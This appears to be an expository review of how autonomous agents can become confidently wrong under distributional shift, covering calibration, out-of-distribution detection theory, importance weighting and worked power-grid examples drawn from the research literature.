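# Confident misperception under distributional shift in autonomous agents, and the harm it can cause

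## The problem and the terms needed to state it

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, with little or no human input at each step. Many such agents use machine learning to judge what situation they are in. When the surroundings differ from the examples the agent learned from, that judgement can be wrong even though the agent assigns it high confidence. The agent may then do damage while its own calculations indicate that it is acting well. AI safety researchers discuss this problem under the heading of distributional shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

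*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard illustration. An agent on a power grid incorrectly but confidently perceives that one region does not have enough power. It concludes that the region urgently needs more and that an overload is unlikely. As a result, it overloads the grid. The scenario is hypothetical and takes up one sentence of the paper.

Three things go wrong in the scenario, and they can occur separately. The judgement about the region is false. The agent holds it with confidence, so it does not take another reading or call an operator. An action then follows that would be helpful if the judgement were true, which is why nothing in the agent's own assessment marks it as harmful. An agent that made the same mistake but put the chance of a shortage at 55% might have stopped to ask. ("Perceives" and "believes" mean here only that the learned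 part of the system puts out a certain judgement and the rest of the system acts on it.)

The paper's evidence that models behave like this was informal and included no figures. Some of its authors had trained speech-recognition systems and noticed that those trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones, yet often remained highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. The paper also warned that safety checks can share the weakness. If a vehicle's safety check depends on its vision system to detect whether the route is clear, unfamiliar data can disable the check without any sign that this has happened. An overload alarm on the grid would fail in the same way if it relied on the same mistaken estimate of demand.

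Amodei and colleagues made the problem precise by imagining a model that learns from one distribution of data, $p_0$, and then operates on another, $p^*$. Developers usually have plenty of labelled examples (examples with the correct answer attached) from $p_0$ and few or none from $p^*$. The model should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. It can meet the second requirement even when it cannot produce a good answer, because it only has to warn that its error is probably large. In the grid scenario, such a warning would have prevented the overload if the agent had acted on it.

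### The agent loop

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings, and a perception module turns the recordings into a judgement about the situation. A planning component uses that judgement to predict the outcome of each available action and picks the best one, and controllers carry it out. The cycle then repeats. On a power grid, the recordings are meter readings and weather data, the judgement might be "the northern region is short", and the action might be to route more power north. In an agent built on a language model, the perception module reads text and the outputs of software tools.

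In the 2016 scenario, the agent misinterprets its readings. Its planning may be faultless, but it finds the best action for a situation that does not exist. The amount of harm depends on what the agent controls. Amodei and colleagues observed that a system that only makes recommendations to people can do only limited damage, whereas one that directly controls an industrial process can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct.

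Engineers try to limit the risk by approving a system only for an operating domain, a set of conditions such as certain roads, weather or grid states. But inputs within that domain can still be unfamiliar to the system. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Chinese signs are outside its operating domain, but a rare European sign is inside it, and the detector may never have learned that sign because it appeared in only a handful of training images. A detector can also miss a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings left it unable to recognise that sign.

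### Three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for the input to a model and $y$ for the correct answer. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the distribution of correct answers for any given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. PJM Interconnection, a grid operator in the eastern United States, faced something close to this on 23 December 2022. S&P Global (2023) reported that temperatures in parts of its territory fell by 29°F in twelve hours, against a previous record of 22°F, and that the cold coincided with a holiday and a weekend. PJM underestimated that day's peak demand by 8%, and explained that "the model had never seen the conditions".

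It is hard to say whether the case fits the strict definition, because the historical record held no comparable day that could show what demand "should" have been. Amodei and colleagues called the covariate-shift assumption very strong and untestable for a related reason. Testing it requires correct answers from $p^*$, which are missing. Under this assumption, a developer can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples resembling the new conditions count for more, and use the weighted examples to estimate the model's performance there. For a day unlike any on record, though, $p_0(x)$ is close to zero, and the estimate becomes too variable to be useful.

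The frequency of outcomes can also shift while each outcome goes on producing the same readings: $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. The technical names are *label shift* and *prior probability shift*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region ran short of power in 20% of evening hours during the training years, and that a certain pattern of meter readings appeared in 90% of the short hours and 5% of the others. A model that has learned these frequencies responds to the pattern by putting the chance of a shortage at

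$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.90}{0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.05} = 0.82.$$

The operator then builds a new line, and shortages fall to 1% of evening hours. With 0.01 and 0.99 in place of 0.20 and 0.80, the same calculation gives 0.15. The model still outputs 82% because none of its inputs reflect the new line. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct the model's old probabilities using Bayes' theorem and the new frequencies of the outcomes, but this requires knowing those frequencies.

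In a *concept shift*, the relation between input and answer, $p(y \mid x)$, changes. This happened to electricity demand in France during the lockdown in the spring of 2020. Models that forecast consumption mainly from the calendar and the weather usually had an average error of about 1%, according to *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020). In the first weeks of lockdown the error was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. Temperatures were ordinary for the season, but on a Tuesday people used electricity roughly as they would on a Saturday. A detector that checked only for unusual dates or weather would have missed the change.

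In both real cases, people used forecasts to run a grid, and no autonomous agent acted on them. The cases show that grids undergo such shifts and that learned forecasts become less accurate as a result. They provide no evidence about confidence or about what an agent would have done in the operators' place.

Real shifts often don't fit these definitions neatly. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes joint shifts, in which $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ change together and a remedy designed for only one of the changes fails. The kinds of shift can also be hard to tell apart. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), it is impossible to distinguish covariate shift from a shift in the frequency of outcomes from data alone. An agent may therefore be unable to work out which correction applies, even if it detects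 a shift.

Agents that learn by trial and error present a complication because their training data have no labels. Hodge and colleagues adopt a distinction between sensory shifts, which change what the agent observes, and semantic shifts, which change how the surroundings respond to its actions. On a power grid, a miscalibrated meter would cause a sensory shift. Losing a transmission line would cause a semantic shift, because the same command would then send power along a different path.

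### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, whether a developer reads it from the model's numerical outputs or the model states it in words. It is useful to an agent only if it tracks accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

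where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of a hundred answers given at 80% confidence, eighty should be right.

The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, calculates it for nine answers from a model that labels pictures as cat, dog or toad. The calculation uses five bands of equal width, two of them empty, and runs as follows.

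| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.0100 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.0278 |
| above 0.8, up to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.0667 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 0.104; a perfectly calibrated model would score 0. Most of the error comes from the top band, which contains a dog that the model labelled a toad with 92% confidence. That band matters most for an agent, because it acts on those answers without checking them. A *confident error* is a wrong judgement held with enough confidence that the agent does not check it.

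The measure has weaknesses that affect how to read experiments. Its value depends on the choice of bands, so sorting the same nine answers into ten bands instead of five raises it to 0.176. It also does not measure skill. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that answers "cat" with 70% confidence for every picture in a set where seven out of ten are cats. Its calibration error is zero, although it cannot tell which pictures show cats. Good calibration does not eliminate confident errors either, since a perfectly calibrated model is still wrong in one out of ten answers it gives with 90% confidence.

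More important for agents, calibration is a property of a model *on some distribution of data*. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were more confident than they were accurate, and that a simple adjustment after training largely corrected this, but their methods assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Their finding about neural networks is also dated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of image models are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Both results concern familiar data, so neither establishes how far anyone can trust a model's confidence on $p^*$.

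### Noise and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty in a model's predictions can have two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as random readings from a faulty meter, and no improvement to the model can remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. A forecast for a kind of storm that is absent from the records has epistemic uncertainty even if every instrument works perfectly.

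One way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their estimates. If every model puts the chance of a shortage at 50%, this suggests that the readings are ambiguous. If half give 99% and half give 1%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests a gap in what the models have learned. The dangerous case is when all of them give 99% and are wrong, because the comparison then shows neither kind of uncertainty.

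The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that agents built on language models ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and look a fact up or defer to someone else when the model lacks it. It also cautions that agents with a shared training history may agree because they make the same errors. *Position* (2025) disputes the strict split into two kinds, each with its own number, arguing that it does not suit agents that hold long exchanges with people, because such an agent can ask a question and remove an uncertainty that had looked irreducible. The distinction still works reasonably well for a grid agent with fixed instruments.

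### The boundaries of the problem and the claim at issue

Some related but distinct problems can cause the same grid overload. An agent that perceives the grid correctly but pursues the wrong goal has a faulty objective, perhaps because its designers rewarded it for delivering power but didn't penalise it for burning out lines. Amodei and colleagues point out that such an agent would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. An agent that an attacker deceives with forged meter readings faces a security problem, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists robustness to adversaries separately from robustness to distributional shift. An agent that correctly predicts the harm its action will do, and acts anyway, has not misperceived anything.

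The remaining claim is that a difference between the training data and the conditions of use makes an agent's perception module err while its confidence stays high, that this confidence keeps the agent from checking its judgement or taking a cautious fallback action, such as stopping or asking a person, and that the agent therefore causes harm it would otherwise have avoided. Cases in which the agent acted despite doubts, or erred on familiar data, do not support the whole claim.

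Several kinds of evidence bear on this claim, but most cover only part of the sequence. Mathematical theory can explain why confidence might stay high on unfamiliar inputs, and under what conditions a false belief makes a harmful action look best. Experiments on perception models measure error and confidence together as researchers change the inputs, but these models don't act. Experiments with robots, simulated vehicles, game-playing programs, simulated grids and language-model agents do include actions, mostly in settings where mistakes do little harm. Crash investigations, vehicle recalls and incident reports on software agents document real harm, but investigators often have to infer the agent's confidence at the time from logs, and may not be able to recover it at all. Trials of safeguards test the claim indirectly. If a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and triggers a fallback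 action reduces the harm, unrecognised error was probably part of the cause.

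## Theory of why a model stays confident on unfamiliar inputs and may not notice its errors

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. It usually arrives at its confidence in two steps: it computes a score for each class, and a fixed formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

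$$\frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}.$$

A grid model might have two classes, "short of power" and "not short". Scores of 2 and 0 put the probability of a shortage at $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.88$. If the first score is proportional to the gap between scheduled and measured supply, and a gap of 100 megawatts produces a score of 2, then a gap of 500 megawatts produces a score of 10. With the second score still at 0, confidence rises to 99.995%, and the implied chance of error falls from about one in eight to one in 22,000. But if the training records contain no gap above 150 megawatts, those records give no evidence about what a gap of 500 means, and a broken meter might be the most likely explanation.

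Softmax also cannot express that no class fits, because its probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently choose one of the two.

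### Confidence far from the training data

Confidence can grow with distance in complex models as well as simple ones. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about neural networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score of class $k$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$.

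An input $x$ multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$ eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. The score of class $k$ in that region is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the constants $a_k$ become negligible and the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ leads the others by a growing margin. By the theorem, for almost every $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, some $\alpha$ makes the network's confidence in one class at least $1 - \epsilon$.

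The theorem requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, but not the attention layers in most language models. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It does not specify how far out an input must lie before the network becomes confident. It shows that the confidence no longer depends on evidence, but not that the confident answer is wrong.

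Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up the pixel values of random-noise images before a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on photographs. Most of the scaled images exceeded the permitted pixel range, but when the researchers forced them back into it, the networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of them. Real photographs had a milder effect. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures of the same kinds and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes.

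The usual correction for overconfidence divides every score by a constant. A ReLU network corrected this way still becomes overconfident on inputs that are far enough out. Halving the scores means an input has to be about twice as far out to reach the same confidence.

### Features that stop predicting, and training that favours certainty

A model can also be confidently wrong about inputs that are well within the range of its training data. Suppose that in a region's past data, a low voltage reading and a warning flag from an old control system both appeared during every shortage and at no other time. A model that relies on either feature classifies every training example correctly, so it cannot learn from the data that voltage is the more reliable sign. The operator then installs a new control system that raises the flag during routine tests. A model that learned to rely on the flag now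 reports shortages during those tests, with a level of confidence that was justified only under the old system.

Collecting more readings from the new system would not reveal the mistake unless someone also recorded whether the region was short. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) illustrates this with two features, either of which could be the right one to rely on after the shift. Even unlimited labelled data from the old conditions and unlabelled data from the new ones could not determine which feature is right, because the two possibilities differ only in the correct labels under the new conditions.

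The training objective tends to raise confidence further. Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A correct answer at 88% confidence gives a loss of about 0.13, and one at 99.995% gives 0.00005. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every example, so training continues to push confidence up. Errors on new data would counteract this, because the loss is very large when a model gives the correct answer a tiny probability, but the training set no longer contains any examples that the network gets wrong. The labels don't teach the network to recognise unfamiliar inputs either, because each one is "short" or "not short" and none means "these readings resemble nothing on record".

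### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces a related pressure on language models through two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. In post-training, developers then adjust it to give more useful and accurate answers.

Errors arise in pretraining even if the text contains no falsehoods. The proof compares generating a true statement with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones, using the probabilities that the model assigns to them. In its simplest form, the result is

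$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the sorting task ("is it valid?"), $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which no one can work out from other birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the analysis predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Pretraining usually keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. A well-calibrated pretrained model will therefore make some errors.

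Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. A typical test awards one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining even when $p$ is 1%. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and the tenth gave partial credit.

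They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.9$, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is right 60% of the time would earn an average of 0.6 points per guess on an ordinary test, but would lose 3 points per guess here, and would do better to abstain.

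Training on human feedback may add to a model's overconfidence. Developers often train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference. A plausible but made-up answer can then score higher than an admission of ignorance.

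These arguments explain why a model gives a definite answer, but a model can do so without assigning that answer a high probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in the autumn. Each answer was definite, but the disagreement between them was a sign of uncertainty that a developer could have measured. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models have reasonably calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Whether a guess becomes a confident error in an agent therefore depends partly on whether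 the software controlling the agent uses the wording of the answer or the probabilities behind it.

Researchers also disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid it by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, doing sums on a calculator and answering "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and others count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues' definition, which does not count "I don't know" as a hallucination, is more useful for an agent that can stop or ask.

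The theory of guessing applies even without distributional shift. Its bounds assume that questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training, and Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions as a further source of error. Shift increases the number of questions the model cannot answer, and the incentive to guess makes the model less likely to respond that it does not have an answer.

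### Two worlds with the same inputs

An agent could still avoid harm if another component detected its errors, but any such component can do only so much. Suppose a pattern of meter readings was rare in the training records, where it always accompanied a shortage. The pattern now appears in 1,000 hours of new readings, and the model labels all of those hours "short" with 95% confidence.

In world A, new factories are drawing more power than planners expected, and all 1,000 judgements are right. In world B, a contractor has installed new meters with the wrong scaling, and all 1,000 are wrong. The readings are identical in both worlds, so any procedure that uses only these readings and the old training data must produce the same result in both, whether it is a confidence score, an ensemble or a separate monitor. The model's true accuracy is 100% in A and 0% in B, so if the procedure estimates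 that accuracy, its estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

Worlds A and B share $p^*(x)$ but differ in $p^*(y \mid x)$. A monitor that sees only inputs is therefore as likely to raise a false alarm in A as a needed one in B. More unlabelled inputs don't change this, because they improve the estimate of $p^*(x)$ but can't be used to tell which $p^*(y \mid x)$ holds. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this argument for models that output a set of plausible answers instead of one.

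The same argument shows why nobody can test for covariate shift without labels. World A is a covariate shift because the pattern has become more common but still means a shortage, whereas in world B its meaning has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows more generally that one can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data if and only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the old distribution and the new inputs, leave exactly one possible $p^*(y \mid x)$. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

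Even a guarantee of covariate shift would not ensure that a model is right about readings that never occurred in training. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that the assumption places no constraint on the correct answers outside the training domain, because there is no old answer for the new one to match. Similarity between the old and new inputs is not enough either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews impossibility theorems in which covariate shift holds and the models under consideration can barely distinguish the old inputs from the new ones, but with high probability the learned model is still wrong more than half the time.

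In a toy example, the training inputs are the even numbers up to 1,000, all labelled "normal", and the new inputs are the odd numbers, for which the right answer is always "short". One fixed rule gives the correct answer for every number, so covariate shift holds. But a model that can only divide the number line at a cut-off can barely separate the two sets. It will learn to answer "normal" everywhere and be wrong about every new input.

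A monitor can still detect that a pattern has become unusually common, and an operator may want to know this in both worlds. But it cannot separate useful alarms from false ones. If the meaning of the inputs changes while their distribution stays the same, as nearly happened in the French lockdown, the monitor cannot detect the change.

### How little old data can reveal about new conditions

Suppose that covariate shift does hold and that the old and new inputs overlap. The weights $w(x) = p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ from the previous section then give an estimate that is correct on average, and an example shows how variable it can be. Take a single input variable that follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and let its mean move from 0 in training to 3 in use. The weight of a training example at $x$ is

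$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{3x - 4.5}.$$

For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $e^{tx}$ is $e^{t^2/2}$. The mean squared weight over the training data is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[w(x)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[e^{6x - 9}\right] = e^{18 - 9} = e^{9} \approx 8{,}100.$$

The *effective sample size* is the number of examples drawn directly from the new conditions that would give a similarly precise estimate. It is approximately the number of training examples divided by the mean squared weight, so 10,000 training examples here are equivalent to about one from the new conditions. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) expresses the same quantity as a share of the sample, here about 0.012%.

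This happens because few training examples lie where the new inputs are. Half of the new inputs exceed 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 training examples do. An example at 0 has a weight of 0.011, one at 3 has a weight of 90, and one at 4 has a weight of 1,800, so a handful of examples determines the result. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the general relation between large squared weights and a small effective sample, and supports remedies such as clipping, which caps the largest weights. Clipping makes the estimate more stable but reduces the influence of the examples that most resemble the new conditions.

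The figure of one example is pessimistic because rare, very large weights dominate the mean square. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that a sample much larger than the mean squared weight guarantees accuracy for any bounded quantity. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the threshold is lower under fairly general conditions, approximately $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old. In this example $D = 4.5$, so the threshold is about 90 examples, and 10,000 seems ample.

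But the threshold is only approximate, and the margin around it can be wide. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the exact result: with $e^{D+t}$ examples, the average relative error is at most

$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\!\left(\log w > D + t/2\right)},$$

where the probability refers to the new distribution. With 10,000 examples, $t$ is about 4.7 and the bound comes to 124%, which guarantees nothing useful. Bringing it down to 35% takes about 15 million examples. The bound is a ceiling and the actual error may be much smaller, but a developer who needs a guarantee cannot rely on that.

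The problem is worse for realistic inputs because they have many variables. If nine independent readings each shift by one standard deviation, the mean squared weight is again $e^9$, even though no single reading looks alarming. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows $p_0$ and $p^*$ exactly, but in practice the developer has to estimate the weights.

### Whether a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs

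A more modest goal is to detect that an input is unfamiliar, without judging whether the model's answer is right. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can do this, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the work. Detection counts as learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, comes as close as desired to the best available rule for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a stated collection.

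If the collection includes every possible pair, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family of rules. The difficulty comes from inputs that could belong to either distribution. The best rule accepts inputs in this overlap if unfamiliar inputs seldom fall there, but rejecting them may be better if unfamiliar inputs concentrate there. The training data look the same in both cases, so they can't show which rule is better.

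Fang and colleagues also show that ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. For the fully connected neural networks they study, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital readings meet this condition, but even in the simplest case, with only one familiar class, the result then requires a family of rules that contains almost every conceivable rule. A more practical positive result applies when the familiar distribution comes from a finite list of candidates. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each candidate, a single rule comes close to the best performance against every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.

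Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered these results too pessimistic because detectors often do reasonably well on standard tests. They relaxed the definition of learnability to let the number of training examples needed vary from case to case. Detection remained impossible in general even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Several additional assumptions made it possible.

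| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Is detection learnable? | Does a fixed number of examples suffice for every case? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general | No |
| A gap of more than a known distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
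| They do not overlap, and the familiar inputs form a convex region | Not with two or more variables | No |
| As above, and the familiar inputs also have a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum size |

The second row corresponds to a simple monitor that accepts an input only when it lies within a distance $\tau$ of some training example. If every unfamiliar input lies more than $\tau$ from the familiar region, the monitor never accepts one. Its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the region. However, someone must supply $\tau$, because the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs from which to measure the gap.

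Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such gaps often exist in the features that a suitably trained network computes from its inputs. Li and colleagues found counterexamples. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance between features ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positive theorems still hold, but a developer cannot assume that a trained network meets their conditions.

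### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a detector of errors. Li and colleagues argue that common methods don't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs either, because they measure something other than unfamiliarity. Confidence-based methods, for example, measure how unsure a classifier is between its known classes. The classifier may be unsure about a familiar photograph that shows both a dog and a ball, but confident about an unfamiliar one that strongly resembles a known class. Across 14 image models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-based methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

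Li and colleagues add that developers often want a model to handle a changed input rather than flag it. A medical classifier should give the same diagnosis when another hospital's scanner produces a slightly different image, so designers make networks insensitive to such changes. This aim conflicts with using the same network's outputs to detect the changes.

One of their language tests shows the difference between unfamiliarity and error. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and then gave it sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, confidence-based methods also accepted over 95% of the SNLI pairs, so they failed to detect the new source. But SNLI uses the same three answers, so the model may have judged many of its pairs correctly, and an agent would have had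 no need to stop at those. Familiar inputs can also produce errors, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch. An agent needs to know whether its present judgement is wrong, and the two-worlds argument shows that it cannot always determine this from inputs alone.

### What density models and ensembles miss

A density model estimates $p_0(x)$, how common an input was in training, without assigning inputs to classes. Li and colleagues explain that the chance that an input came from an unfamiliar distribution depends on the ratio of its density under that distribution to its density under the familiar one. A density model estimates only the familiar density, so a low value does not by itself establish that an input is unfamiliar.

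In a one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A monitor that uses the correct density for the familiar inputs scores values as stranger the farther they are from 0, in either direction. It ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one 86% of the time. A monitor that uses a badly wrong density, centred far to the left, scores larger values as stranger and ranks the pair correctly 92% of the time. The more accurate density does worse here because it doesn't capture the fact that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger.

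High density can also mislead when there are many variables. If 1,000 independent meter readings are each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable point is the one where every reading is 0. Random variation places nearly all real days at a distance of about 32 from that point. If a communications fault replaces every reading with its long-run average, a monitor that looks for low density will rate the result as more normal than any real day.

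An ensemble, which relies on disagreement between its models, fails for a different reason. Li and colleagues explain that as familiar data accumulate, fewer different models fit them, so the ensemble's models converge and disagree less, even on unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, the disagreement would vanish, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment with pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the researchers approximated the range of models that fitted the data. As they added training data, that range shrank and detection worsened towards the level of a single model.

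When training data is limited, models that rely on the same feature make the same error. If every model in an ensemble learned to rely on the old control system's warning flag, all of them will report a shortage during a routine test. Disagreement between the models reveals a gap in the data only if they happened to fill it differently.

### What further assumptions make possible

The impossibility results apply when nothing is known about the shift. Engineers can usually make some assumptions about it, and each one rules out some of the possibilities that would otherwise look identical. For example, *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) shows how to estimate a model's calibration on new data without new labels when only the frequency of outcomes has changed. In tests on identifying tumours, the method worked across a wide range of changes in frequency, with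 the largest errors in the smallest samples.

Unsupervised risk estimation seeks to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data by making assumptions about the errors themselves. Suppose that three models judge whether a region is short of power, that they err independently of one another, and that each errs equally often whether or not there is a shortage. In new conditions, models 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. Doubling each rate of agreement and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If $q_1$ is the accuracy of model 1, then

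$$(2q_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

so $q_1$ is either 90% or 10%. The same method gives 80% or 20% for model 2 and 70% or 30% for model 3. The two solutions are again two worlds with identical data, and only the assumption that the models do better than chance selects the first. Independence is equally important. Three models that share the same misleading feature agree all the time, and the formula then puts their accuracy at 100% when it may be zero. Sensors that work on different physical principles offer better grounds for assuming independence than models trained on the same records.

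Distance-aware models address the growth of confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved a companion theorem for radial basis function networks, which compute their scores from the input's distance to each training example. Far from every example, all the scores approach zero and softmax divides its probability equally among the classes. If $K$ is the number of classes, $\gamma$ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades and $a$ is the greatest total difference between the weights of two classes, every probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest example satisfies

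$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{a}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right).$$

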